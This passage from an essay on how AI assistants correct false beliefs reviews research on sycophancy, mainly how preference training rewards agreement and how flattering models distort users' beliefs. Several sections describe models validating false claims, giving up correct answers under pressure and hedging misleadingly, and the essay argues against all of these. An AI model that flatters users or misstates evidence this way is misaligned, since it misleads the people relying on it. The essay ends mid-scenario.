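The experiment doesn't prove this explanation, because the researchers never asked participants what the answer had said about the statement. Some may have understood that the answer disagreed with the statement but not believed the answer. Asking that question would show how much of the problem is misunderstanding and how much is disbelief.

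Misunderstanding would also help explain why gentle wording did no visible harm in the other experiments. Dr Jones's affirming reply confirmed part of what Tom said and then disagreed without calling his claim false, much like the answers that failed with English and German speakers. But the reply was one short paragraph only about Tom's claim, so readers could hardly miss the disagreement. The hedged social media reply was also brief and cited a fact-checker's verdict. Softening seems most likely to mislead people when the correction is a small part of a long and otherwise helpful answer.

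Guidelines for textbooks that correct misconceptions similarly recommend direct phrases such as "This is incorrect". Managers and teachers often put criticism between two compliments, but *Pushback in a Haystack* cites studies from workplaces and classrooms suggesting that this doesn't work well. Some models now also put compliments before and after their corrections of false statements.

### The combination nobody tested

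None of the four groups read an answer that combined explicit refutation with affirmation. The researchers considered adding a group that did, but couldn't find enough examples because the models rarely wrote such answers. That group would have been the closest test of a courteous correction. Without it, the experiment can't show whether affirmation weakens an explicit refutation.

Even that group would have been an imperfect test, because a courteous correction neither praises nor confirms the user's statement. A better experiment would put the same plain sentence, such as "apricot seeds don't cure cancer", into every answer. One version would add sympathy for the user, another praise for the idea, and a third nothing. Researchers could then measure what people believed and whether they noticed the correction.

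### Directness in different languages

The Chinese result might suggest that an assistant should be direct in English and indirect in Chinese. Some researchers distinguish low-context cultures, in which people tend to say what they mean, from high-context ones, in which they leave more for the listener to infer. They usually class German and English speakers as low-context and Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba speakers as high-context. The models' answers fitted this pattern, since most of their pushback in Chinese, Hindi or Yoruba was only indirect.

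But indirect pushback without praise didn't work on Chinese speakers, as it should have if they were simply better at picking up hints. Perhaps the praise made them more willing to accept the hint. The result could also be due to chance, since it comes from about 25 people and is one of twelve combinations of language and answer.

The groups differed in other ways. Each language had its own set of false statements and answers, and the Chinese speakers were better educated on average than the German and English speakers. They could live in any country, and they read the instructions in English. To learn whether language matters, researchers would need to use translations of the same statements and answers.

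We also can't assume that models follow local norms of politeness. Five of the seven models praised users' statements most in Hindi, although research on compliments suggests that people in South Asia are more sparing with praise than Americans. The researchers left Hindi and Yoruba out of the experiment with readers because the models' answers didn't consistently sound natural. Until someone replicates the Chinese result, an assistant can use the polite forms a language normally requires and still say clearly that a claim is false.

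### A kind and unmistakable answer

For the user who asks where to buy apricot seeds, an answer might read:

"I'm so sorry about your mother. Apricot seeds don't cure cancer, and they could poison her, so I urge you not to buy them. Doctors have tested amygdalin, the compound in the seeds, and found that it doesn't help. The body turns it into cyanide. If you know of someone who got better while eating them, they may also have been having surgery or chemotherapy. It makes sense that you want to do something for her yourself. If you tell me what treatment she's having, I can suggest meals that might be easier for her to eat, or help you write down questions for her doctor."

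The reply opens with a single sentence of sympathy about the user's mother. In the experiments with Dr Jones and the Facebook teacher, people responded better to a speaker who acknowledged their point of view. There is no good evidence that acknowledgement makes the correction itself more persuasive, so it shouldn't delay the verdict for long.

The second sentence says that the seeds don't cure cancer, without "may" or "some experts think", because the English and German speakers changed their beliefs reliably only after explicit refutation. The same sentence answers the request for a shop, so someone who skims the reply for a place to buy the seeds will find the warning there.

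The sentences about amygdalin and cyanide are there to give the user reasons, because the conspiracy dialogues lost most of their effect when the AI stopped offering evidence. The sentence about surgery and chemotherapy gives another explanation for a recovery, as the rags did for the warehouse fire. Its "may" is accurate because the assistant doesn't know what treatment that person had, and the hedge doesn't extend to the claim about the seeds.

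"It makes sense that you want to do something for her yourself" uses the affirming step of the empathetic refutational interview. It affirms the motive without calling the seeds natural, thoughtful or promising. The offer at the end gives the user another way to act on that motive, much as motivational interviewing tries to build on what a patient already cares about. There is no strong evidence that either sentence changes beliefs, but both are honest and may keep the user talking to the assistant instead of looking for a shop.

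The answer is only about 110 words because every extra paragraph about diet or treatment would make the second sentence easier to miss. If the user wants more detail, the assistant can give it in the next reply.

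## Why users and training favour validating answers

*Pushback in a Haystack* found that, by default, AI models tend to mix disagreement with praise or let false claims pass. One likely reason is that developers train models on people's ratings, which tend to favour agreement.

### How ratings become behaviour

To build a chatbot, developers usually start by training a language model to predict the next word in a large collection of text. They then fine-tune it on example conversations so that it answers questions instead of just continuing them. Later, in preference training, they adjust it towards the answers people like.

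Suppose the apricot question comes up in preference training. The chatbot writes one answer that corrects the claim and one that praises the idea, and a rater picks the better one. The developer collects thousands of such choices and trains a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict them. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

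Nobody in this process checks what raters end up believing. Raters may reward the correction if they know about amygdalin, but otherwise they have to judge the answer by how it sounds.

Even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect. Suppose that when two answers are otherwise equally good, raters choose the one that agrees with the user 56 times out of 100. A reward model that fits these choices will score the agreeing answer higher by ln(56 ÷ 44), or 0.24. Developers usually limit how far preference training can move the chatbot from its starting point. In the standard version of the method, the odds that the chatbot agrees become:

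new odds = old odds × e^(score difference ÷ β)

Here β is the strength of the limit. If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, the new odds are about 11 to 1 in favour of agreement, so the chatbot agrees 92% of the time even though the raters preferred agreement 56% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a theoretical account of this kind of amplification.

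*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides early evidence that raters reward agreement. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers that raters had compared for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. GPT-4 labelled how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's views. The researchers then estimated how much each feature raised the chance that a rater would prefer an answer. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors.

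But no single feature changed the chance that raters would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness raised that chance too. When raters compared a well-written answer that confirmed a mistake with one that corrected it, they tended to prefer the correction, though not reliably. As Sharma and colleagues selected answers more strongly by their scores from Claude 2's preference model, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Ratings therefore reward both truth and agreement, which conflict when a user holds a false belief.

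### How far ratings are to blame

Agreeing with a user is sometimes correct, as when the user says that apricot seeds are poisonous. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated such cases from agreement with claims that needed correcting, using three collections of human preferences, including Anthropic's. The figures below are the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

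| User's claim | Anthropic's raters | Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site | Community Alignment, raters in five countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Much of the preference for agreement was therefore a preference for agreeing with people who were right. Training on that preference could still teach a model to agree with people who are wrong. The last row also suggests that the problem depends heavily on who rates the answers and what the developer asks them to judge. But that row concerns conduct, so it doesn't show how raters would treat a false claim about cancer.

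Developers also use AI models as raters, with written instructions on what to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using instructions that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model whose instructions de-emphasised them. They chose these values because they were likely to have this effect, and when they chose values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Still, the result shows that a developer who asks only for kindness could also get some sycophancy.

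Sycophancy may also begin before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After fine-tuning on example conversations, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

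This is good evidence that preference training isn't the only cause, but it doesn't rule out an influence from ratings. Larger models that had been through preference training wrote many of the example conversations. By imitating them, a small model could pick up habits they had learned from ratings. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't trace this influence.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it had become too flattering. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it.

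Users of Anthropic's chatbot show a similar preference. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 rated interactions on Claude.ai. Conversations that risked distorting the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a persecution story, got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. We don't know how the same users would have rated a correction, so we can't conclude that the distortion caused the higher ratings. A preference model that Anthropic had trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers also didn't reliably discourage such responses.

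### What validation does to people

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments about personal conflicts, with 1,604 participants in total. In the first, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI's verdict on it. In the second, 800 participants exchanged eight rounds of messages with GPT-4o about a real conflict in their lives. The researchers had told the model to treat the participant's behaviour as either reasonable or unreasonable.

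In the second experiment, people who got the sycophantic model rated themselves about a point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher for quality and trusted it 8% to 9% more. Their average rating of how likely they were to use it again for similar questions was 13% higher, a rise of about 0.6 points.

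The comparison model was told to find fault, so some of the gap may reflect people's dislike of being condemned. A model that weighed both sides might have lost less approval. People described the flattering model as fair and objective as often as they did the critical one, which is the most worrying result for anyone relying on users to notice sycophancy.

Political conversations gave similar results. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, summarise experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which brief chats with a sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and made people more certain of them. People also thought they were more intelligent and empathetic afterwards, and were more willing to use the sycophantic AI again.

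Batista and Griffiths show that even a perfectly rational user can be misled, so vanity is not the only possible explanation for this. They used a classic puzzle in which people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule. The real rule was that all three numbers are even. Suppose a user thinks this rule and a narrower one, "even numbers going up by two", are equally likely. The narrower rule allows far fewer sequences, so each sequence that fits it is more probable under that rule than under the real one.

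If 8-10-12 is ten times as probable under the narrower rule and the AI offers it as a further example, the user should multiply the odds on that rule by ten. Two such examples turn even odds into 100 to 1, leaving the user 99% sure of something false. The arithmetic is correct, but the user has assumed that the AI picked its examples without regard to the guess. A single sequence such as 14-2-30 would have ruled out the guess.

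Batista and Griffiths also prove that this process brings a population no closer to the truth on average. People become surer of their guesses, whether right or wrong, while the share holding each view stays the same.

They then tested 557 people, who each made three guesses while GPT-5.1 supplied the examples:

| How the AI chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
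|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

With no instructions, the model did about as badly as when the researchers told it to confirm people's guesses. The puzzle was abstract and participants didn't care about the answer, so the size of the effect may not carry over to beliefs about health. The mechanism could still carry over, and it doesn't require false statements. An assistant that gave the apricot user three true stories of people who ate the seeds and recovered would be supplying evidence in the same way.

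Longer use has social effects too. For *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Those given an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal problems. By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people given a neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with others. They were no more certain of their views than the neutral group, so the study didn't clearly show the inflated confidence seen in single conversations.

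### The accuracy-first assistant

If users like being agreed with, they should give lower ratings to an assistant built to put accuracy first. Naveed and Fain (2026) tested this in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told the "objective" version to judge claims on their merits, disagree when appropriate and remain respectful. The default version had no special instructions. The "soft" version looked for what was reasonable in the user's view and disagreed very gently, and the "hard" version put agreement ahead of accuracy.

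All four did about equally well on ordinary knowledge questions, with 53% to 54% right. The differences appeared when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer:

| | Objective | Default | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers after pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Discussions in which the person's opinion changed | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| Discussions in which the person's confidence fell | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |

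The bottom two rows come from a separate study in which 200 people each used one version to discuss three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. On five-point scales, the objective version scored 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, while the default scored 4.41 and 4.26. People also rated the objective version as less respectful than any of the others, by 0.7 to 0.8 points after statistical adjustment.

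Participants changed their opinions about equally often whichever version they talked to. The objective version tended to move people towards disagreeing with the proposals. It also lowered their confidence more often than the default did, though the evidence for an overall difference in confidence was borderline. In another study, 198 people wrote emails and revised them with the AI's feedback. The finished emails were about equally good in all four groups.

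These results don't show how people react when an AI corrects a false belief. Whether governments should ban single-use plastics is a policy question without a factual answer, so a changed opinion could be an improvement or a mistake. An assistant may also seem presumptuous when it disagrees about policy, but not when it reports the results of a cancer trial. The accuracy scores came from factual questions with a simulated user, so no participant rated an assistant for keeping a correct answer. The instructions also changed tone and agreement together, and Naveed and Fain say they can't tell which change people disliked.

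The soft version most resembles an assistant that softens its corrections. It gave up correct answers more often than the default did, and people didn't rate it significantly higher on respect, satisfaction or trust. On this evidence, making an already agreeable model softer makes it less accurate without noticeably increasing people's approval.

### Whether warmth has to cost accuracy

Users might accept plain corrections from an otherwise kind assistant, but training a model to be kind may make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), three of the researchers behind the three-week study, had earlier tested this in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They had GPT-4o rewrite the AI's side of 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style while keeping the facts the same, then trained five models on the rewritten conversations.

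The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on general knowledge, common myths, conspiracy theories and medicine, with error rates about 7 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 12 points when the user also expressed an emotion. It was especially large when that emotion was sadness. Warm models are most likely to give wrong answers to people like the apricot user, who is frightened for their mother and wrong about the seeds.

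Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style to check whether any extra training would have the same effect. These models did about as well as the originals or better.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the conclusion. They trained three models on a larger set of similar conversations and added a version trained on the original, unrewritten answers. That version lost about as much reliability as the warm one. On a test of common myths, for example, one model fell from 74% correct to 65% with either kind of training. The researchers attribute these losses to the mismatch between chatty training conversations and factual test questions.

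In a second experiment, researchers matched the training examples to the tasks and varied the tone, using a direct tone for maths, a firm one where users pressed for agreement and a warm one for emotional support. This mostly avoided the losses. But models trained to be warm about everything still scored lower on a test of honesty under pressure, falling from 0.50 to 0.27, from 0.31 to 0.22 and from 0.68 to 0.55. Models trained with the varied tone scored higher than the warm ones in all three cases.

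The two studies disagree about how much harm warmth does, but neither supports using it indiscriminately. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that developers can separate warmth from agreement if they train a model on when each is appropriate. The varied tone still left plenty of sycophancy, with one model's rate of resisting the user's opinion rising from 3.7% to only 9.6%.

Instructing a model to put accuracy first can make it too reluctant to validate users. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with and without such an instruction. The instruction reduced sycophancy in every model, but seven of the eight also failed more often to give validation that the user's situation warranted. Such a model might tell the apricot user that the seeds are useless without acknowledging the news about their mother. A developer who tests only for sycophancy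 would count that response as a success, but users would probably rate it lower, which would push the next round of training back towards agreement.

### A convenient justification

The backfire effect provides a respectable justification for agreeable answers. A developer whose model hedges about apricot seeds could say that a plain answer would only have entrenched the belief. The developer could sincerely think so, because user ratings seem to confirm it. If correction annoys users and validation pleases them, a developer can easily assume that the annoyed users now hold their belief more firmly and the pleased ones are open to persuasion.

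Users' objections and ratings do not reliably show whether an answer helped them. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, people warned about ChatGPT's political bias argued back more but still gave up much of their false belief. In the conflict experiments, the people who rated a sycophantic AI most highly were more certain that they had been right.

The pursuit of approval also explains sycophancy better than the prevention of backfire does. An assistant that softened its answers to avoid worldview backfire would do so mainly for beliefs that matter to people's identity. Yet Sharma and colleagues found that assistants went along with users who credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, such as John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath, even though the same assistants could name the right poet when asked. Few people's identity depends on who wrote that poem. The models that Yang and colleagues tested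 also abandoned correct answers to maths problems when users objected.

Training on approval would produce hedged and flattering answers whether or not corrections ever backfired, so a model's tendency to soften corrections is not evidence that softening helps persuade people. Softening could still help, even if the model learned it for bad reasons.

### The assistant nobody uses

The best argument for softer answers is that an assistant can't correct people who stop using it, and this holds whether or not the backfire effect is real. If plain answers drive users to a more flattering competitor, the honest assistant may leave the public worse informed than a tactful one that kept its users.

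The strength of this reply depends on how many users leave after a plain correction. Suppose a user would bring an assistant ten false beliefs over a year. A plain correction lowers each belief by 3 points on a ten-point scale, and a softened one lowers it by half a point. If softened corrections never drive anyone away, all ten together remove 5 points. If a fifth of users leave after each plain correction, the average user gets about 4.5 corrections, which remove about 13 points. Plain correction does worse only if more than about 60% of users leave each time.

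These numbers are invented, and they don't account for what happens to people after they leave. A competitor might strengthen their other false beliefs, or they might lose help that mattered more than any correction, such as advice on their mother's treatment. But the example shows why a small loss of users isn't enough to decide whether an assistant should correct people. Someone who leaves because of a correction has usually read it, and an assistant that keeps users by validating their false beliefs gains no corrections by keeping them unless it eventually corrects them.

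Most of the evidence on retention is about what people say they would do. The 13% increase that Cheng and colleagues reported was in people's stated intention to use the AI again, measured immediately after one conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues came a little closer to measuring real choices in another of their 2026 experiments, in which 500 people briefly tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without knowing which was which. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI and nearly half chose one of the other two. Those who chose the sycophantic AI tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

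People's behaviour in these experiments gives less cause for alarm. Over the three weeks of the longer study, people assigned to the challenging AI were no more likely to drop out than those assigned to the sycophantic one, although participants were paid to finish and couldn't switch to another AI. In Naveed and Fain's opinion study, people who rated the objective version poorly didn't cut their conversations short either, averaging 3.6 exchanges per topic compared with 3.4 for the default version.

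All of these conversations were about personal problems or policy. Someone who asks where to buy apricot seeds and learns that the seeds are poisonous may be disappointed, but may also be glad to have asked. To find out whether such people come back, a developer could randomly assign users to plain, courteous or softened corrections, then track how often they return and what they believe over several months. If the developer tracked only how often users return, softened corrections could look best simply because they kept more people who still think the seeds work.

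## Can greater persuasiveness justify a softened answer?

Suppose a developer ran that experiment and found that softened corrections left some users with more accurate beliefs. The developer would still have to decide whether an assistant may misdescribe the evidence to make people's beliefs more accurate. Calculating how often plain corrections would have to backfire before softer ones did better wouldn't settle that question.

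### How common backfire would have to be

Imagine that users rate the apricot claim from 0 to 100. A plain correction lowers belief by 10 points in most people and raises it by 10 points in a share of them, *q*. A softened correction lowers belief by 4 points in everyone. The average fall after the plain correction is:

10 × (1 − *q*) − 10 × *q* = 10 − 20*q*

If the plain correction backfires on one person in ten, belief in the false claim falls by 8 points on average, twice as much as with the softened correction. The two do equally well when 10 − 20*q* = 4, where *q* is the share of people on whom the plain correction backfires. This gives *q* = 30%, so the plain correction does better on average if it backfires on fewer than three people in ten.

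The same steps work for other numbers. If the plain correction lowers belief by P points in most people and raises it by B in the rest, and the softened one lowers it by S, then:

break-even *q* = (P − S) ÷ (P + B)

| Assumption | P | B | S | Break-even *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 10 | 4 | 30% |
| Half the readers miss the softened verdict | 10 | 10 | 2 | 40% |
| Readers take the softened answer as agreement | 10 | 10 | −2 | 60% |
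| The softened answer works nearly as well | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10% |
| Each backfire is three times as large | 10 | 30 | 4 | 15% |
| The plain correction is only half as effective | 5 | 10 | 4 | 7% |

A softer answer can work better than a plain correction if it loses little of the correction's effect, if backfires are large, or if the plain correction hardly works. It could also work better if its effect lasted longer, but no study has found that it does.

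The evidence points to a *q* far below 30%. When Swire-Thompson and colleagues tested 21 false claims, noticeable rises in belief were rarer after a correction than without one. There is also little reason to credit the softened answer with a 4-point gain, since hedged pushback on its own didn't reliably improve readers' beliefs. If S is zero, the break-even point rises to 50%.

Averages can hide what matters most, which is whether the user buys the seeds. Suppose people buy them if their belief is above 50. Using the original numbers, the result depends on where they start:

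| Belief before the answer | Who buys after a plain correction | Who buys after a softened one |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | Those who backfire | Nobody |
| 53 | Those who backfire | Nobody |
| 58 | Those who backfire | Everybody |
| 80 | Everybody | Everybody |

For the people in the first two rows, a softened answer works better even if backfire is rare. But they hardly needed correcting, and the people at 45 wouldn't have bought the seeds anyway. At 58, a plain answer stops nearly everybody from buying them, while a softened one stops nobody. At 80, neither is enough, and the assistant would need a stronger correction.

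To soften its answer only for users who are likely to backfire, the assistant would need a very good way of identifying them. Suppose 5% of users would backfire, and a detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of everyone else. Researchers have no detector anywhere near this good. Among 1,000 users, it would flag 40 of the 50 who would backfire and 95 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 135 flagged users, or 29.6%, would backfire. That is just below the break-even point, so the assistant would do slightly better to correct even the flagged users plainly.

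### Misstating the evidence

On these numbers, softening a correction does not make it more persuasive, so the argument for softening fails even without ethical objections. But the numbers could change, and some objections would hold even if it did.

The softened answer about apricot seeds told the user that the evidence "is still debated". Philosophers usually define a lie as a statement the speaker believes to be false and makes to deceive. People disagree about whether an AI believes anything, but a developer who chose that wording, knowing trials had found no benefit, would be lying through the assistant.

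Every statement in a softened answer can be true. Apricot seeds do contain natural compounds, and some people do find them fascinating. In *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), the philosopher Jennifer Saul imagines a man who wants to kill a guest who has a severe peanut allergy. He cooks with peanut oil, and when the guest asks about peanuts, he truthfully answers that he didn't put any in. Saul argues that he is no better than if he had lied, and that misleading people isn't in general morally better than lying to them.

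Some philosophers defend the distinction between lying and misleading by arguing that a misled listener shares responsibility for the false conclusion, having drawn it themselves, and could have asked another question. That defence might work for two lawyers negotiating a contract, but it is weak for someone who has no way of knowing that "natural compounds" includes one that the body turns into cyanide.

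A hedged answer that lowers a user's belief in the apricot claim by 4 points may also leave the user with a new false belief, that doctors are divided about the seeds. A rating of the apricot claim wouldn't detect this. If the oncologist then dismisses the seeds outright, the user may conclude that the oncologist is closed-minded and listen less carefully to advice about chemotherapy.

### When choosing words becomes manipulation

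Anyone who explains something chooses words partly for their effect. A teacher picks the example most likely to convince the class, and a doctor may mention the risk of poisoning first because patients remember it. If all such choices were manipulation, any competent correction would be manipulation too.

In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Robert Noggle argued that manipulators try to make another person's beliefs, desires or feelings fall short of the standards that the manipulators themselves accept. A salesman who frightens a customer about a danger he knows to be trivial is manipulating her, but a doctor who frightens a patient about a real danger is not, because the doctor is trying to make the fear fit the facts. By this standard, "I'm sorry about your mother" is not manipulation. "The evidence is still debated" is, because the speaker knows it misrepresents the evidence, even if the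 speaker hopes it will eventually lead the user away from the seeds.

Another way to find the line is to imagine the speaker explaining their choice of words to the user. A speaker could say "I mentioned your mother first because I could see you were worried" without weakening the effect. Admitting "I told you it was debated because I thought you'd argue if I told you the truth" would ruin it and probably make the user angry.

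### What happens when users find out

Users who learned that an assistant softened its verdicts would have good reason to trust it less, even about other subjects. Suppose people ask about 100 health claims, of which 20 are open questions and 80 are false. An honest assistant calls only the 20 open ones "still debated". An assistant that also says this about a quarter of the false ones, to spare people's feelings, uses the phrase 40 times and is wrong in half of them. Even when it used the phrase correctly, a user who knew this couldn't tell whether the claim was an open question or false.

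We can roughly estimate the harm by assuming that discovering the practice would weaken later corrections by 28%, as DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning about political bias did. Each later correction that would have lowered belief by 10 points would then lower it by 2.8 points less. Softening the answer for someone who would otherwise have backfired gains 14 points, because their belief falls by 4 instead of rising by 10. Five later corrections would cancel that gain, and softening gains nothing for users who would not have backfired. The real harm could be smaller or larger, because reading a warning about bias is different from discovering a deception.

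A friend who softens an answer knows the person, sees how they react, and can correct it later. An AI developer sets one policy for millions of people it will never meet, so if the policy is a mistake, the assistant repeats it everywhere. Users can also compare answers. If the assistant tells a woman who doubts apricot seeds that they don't work, but tells her sister, who believes in them, that the question is debated, the two can discover by talking that it fitted the facts to the listener.

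Sissela Bok observed in *Lying* (1978) that people who tell white lies tend to judge each one by the little harm it does and overlook how the lies add up. A developer's policy of softening answers applies to many conversations from the start, so its harm is the total across all of them.

### The consequentialist reply

Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, can accept every drawback described above and still disagree. Suppose a large trial assigned a million believers in apricot seeds to plain or softened answers, followed them for a year, and found 2,000 fewer poisonings among those who got the softened ones. A developer who kept the plain answers would be choosing to let people be poisoned so that its assistant could keep a clean record of honesty. Losing trust does harm too, but the trial would have captured much of that harm and still found fewer poisonings with softened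 answers.

Another argument for softening an answer is that what the reader takes from a sentence matters more than what it literally means. If some people hear "that's false" as "you're a fool" and stop reading, they learn less of the truth from a plain answer than they would from a hedged one. On this view, the hedge puts the correction in terms they can take in. And if honesty matters because people need true beliefs to run their own lives, the answer that leaves them with truer beliefs seems to respect them more.

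This is a serious argument, and such a trial would be hard to ignore. But a softened answer would have to beat the best honest answer, and the trial compared it only with a plain one. If people stop reading because they feel insulted, the assistant can be more courteous and still be honest. The trial would need a group that got a courteous correction with specific evidence, and perhaps another whose assistant asked about their reasons first. Softening would be justified only if it saved people whom none of the honest answers could save.

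Secrecy is a harder problem for the consequentialist. Henry Sidgwick accepted in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that, if only results count, it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly. The softened answer depends on this kind of secrecy, because it stops working once people know that "debated" can mean "false". A company probably can't keep such a secret the way one person might, because researchers test its product every day.

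Developers are also poor judges of when the exception applies, because agreeable answers earn them better ratings. A consequentialist who knows this might well choose a firm rule against misstating evidence, just as someone who wants to drink less may find it easier not to keep wine at home.

If the stakes were high and overwhelming evidence showed that a softened answer would persuade people when no honest wording could, a consistent consequentialist should soften the answer. Anyone who still objected would have to argue that people have a right not to be deceived, even for their own good. Philosophers have debated this for centuries, but developers don't need to settle it to decide what their assistants should say about apricot seeds as a cancer cure, because nobody has produced such evidence.

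### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. In the 27 October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models not to mislead users, either by stating falsehoods or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change what users understood. It ruled out even white lies. In one example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. The model may sympathise and offer to talk about rebuilding trust, but it may not say it is sure she will forgive him.

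OpenAI's 2025 rules on sycophancy addressed softening almost directly. The model could empathise with someone's reasons for a view, but the facts in its answer were not supposed to depend on how the person phrased the question. OpenAI counted selective emphasis as a way of steering people, and wanted clear answers without "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists. In the same passage, it told the model not to try to persuade the user. Softening an answer to make it more persuasive therefore conflicts with these rules in both aim and method.

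In one less reassuring example, a user asks for an opinion of a haiku that doesn't have the traditional 5-7-5 syllables. The approved answer praises the poem for a paragraph, suggests an extra detail, and only then mentions the syllables, in half a sentence that also calls the departure "perfectly fine". That is polite for a poem, but if a model learned to respond to medical claims in the same way, readers would tend to miss its verdict.

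OpenAI's honesty rules are also defaults. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as "anchors for trust" that only explicit instructions can override. A business that builds its own chatbot on OpenAI's models can give such instructions, although OpenAI warns that using its models to mislead people may break its usage policies. For ChatGPT itself, OpenAI promises never to deliberately compromise objectivity through its own hidden instructions.

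OpenAI replaced that version on 29 October 2026 with one organised around five values, including honesty, care and support for people's ability to make their own choices. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes honesty in the new version as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the two versions similar in philosophy but regretted that OpenAI had removed its guidance on kindness and loving humanity, along with other rules it regarded as matters of style.

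Mowshowitz also quotes a new passage that bears on the consequentialist reply. OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", but also against one that privately decides what someone really wants, which risks "paternalism or worse". The model may point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it may not treat its prediction of that regret as the user's decision. An assistant that hid a verdict because it expected the user to reason badly would be making a similar mistake.

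Anthropic goes further on honesty. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) stops just short of making it an absolute rule for the company's Claude models. It rules out white lies and false impressions created with technically true statements. Claude may choose what to emphasise and frame things compassionately, but it should generally avoid being deliberately vague. Anthropic also uses a version of the disclosure test, treating influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable revealing as a sign that something has gone wrong. Mowshowitz explains in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that some statements don't count as lies, such as those Claude makes when it plays devil's advocate or a character. Anthropic bases its strictness partly on ordinary ethics and partly on Claude's position and influence in society. The second reason is close to the argument about scale.

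The two companies therefore agree about apricot seeds. They differ over who could change the answer, because OpenAI lets explicit instructions override its default, while Anthropic treats honesty as part of Claude's character. Both documents describe intended behavior. OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, and Anthropic writes on the constitution's web page that Claude may not always live up to it.

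### When the evidence really is uncertain

When the evidence is mixed, an accurate answer includes a hedge. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec gives the example of a user who gets dizzy when standing up and asks what is wrong. The model should explain the most likely cause and mention others. Simply announcing a diagnosis would break the rules, because one sentence from the user isn't enough to confirm it. The spec's rule of thumb is to express uncertainty whenever it should affect what the user does, and to take more care when a mistake could be serious.

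Even so, it ranked a confident right answer above a hedged right one. It also told models to leave definitive medical advice to professionals, which a cautious model could take as a reason to hedge on every medical question. But a model can report that trials of amygdalin found no benefit without a doctor examining the mother, because that is information about the trials.

An assistant can check whether a hedge reflects the evidence or placates the user by considering whether it would say the same thing to someone with the opposite view. If small trials have had mixed results on whether ginger eases nausea during chemotherapy, the assistant should say so to enthusiasts and sceptics alike. If it calls apricot seeds a "debated" cancer treatment only when talking to believers, it is hedging to please them. When one answer covers both subjects, the assistant should make clear that the hedge applies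 only to ginger.

### A person in distress

Suppose the user writes a year later, after the mother has died. The user had been giving her apricot seeds and asks, "At least they gave her a chance, didn't they?"

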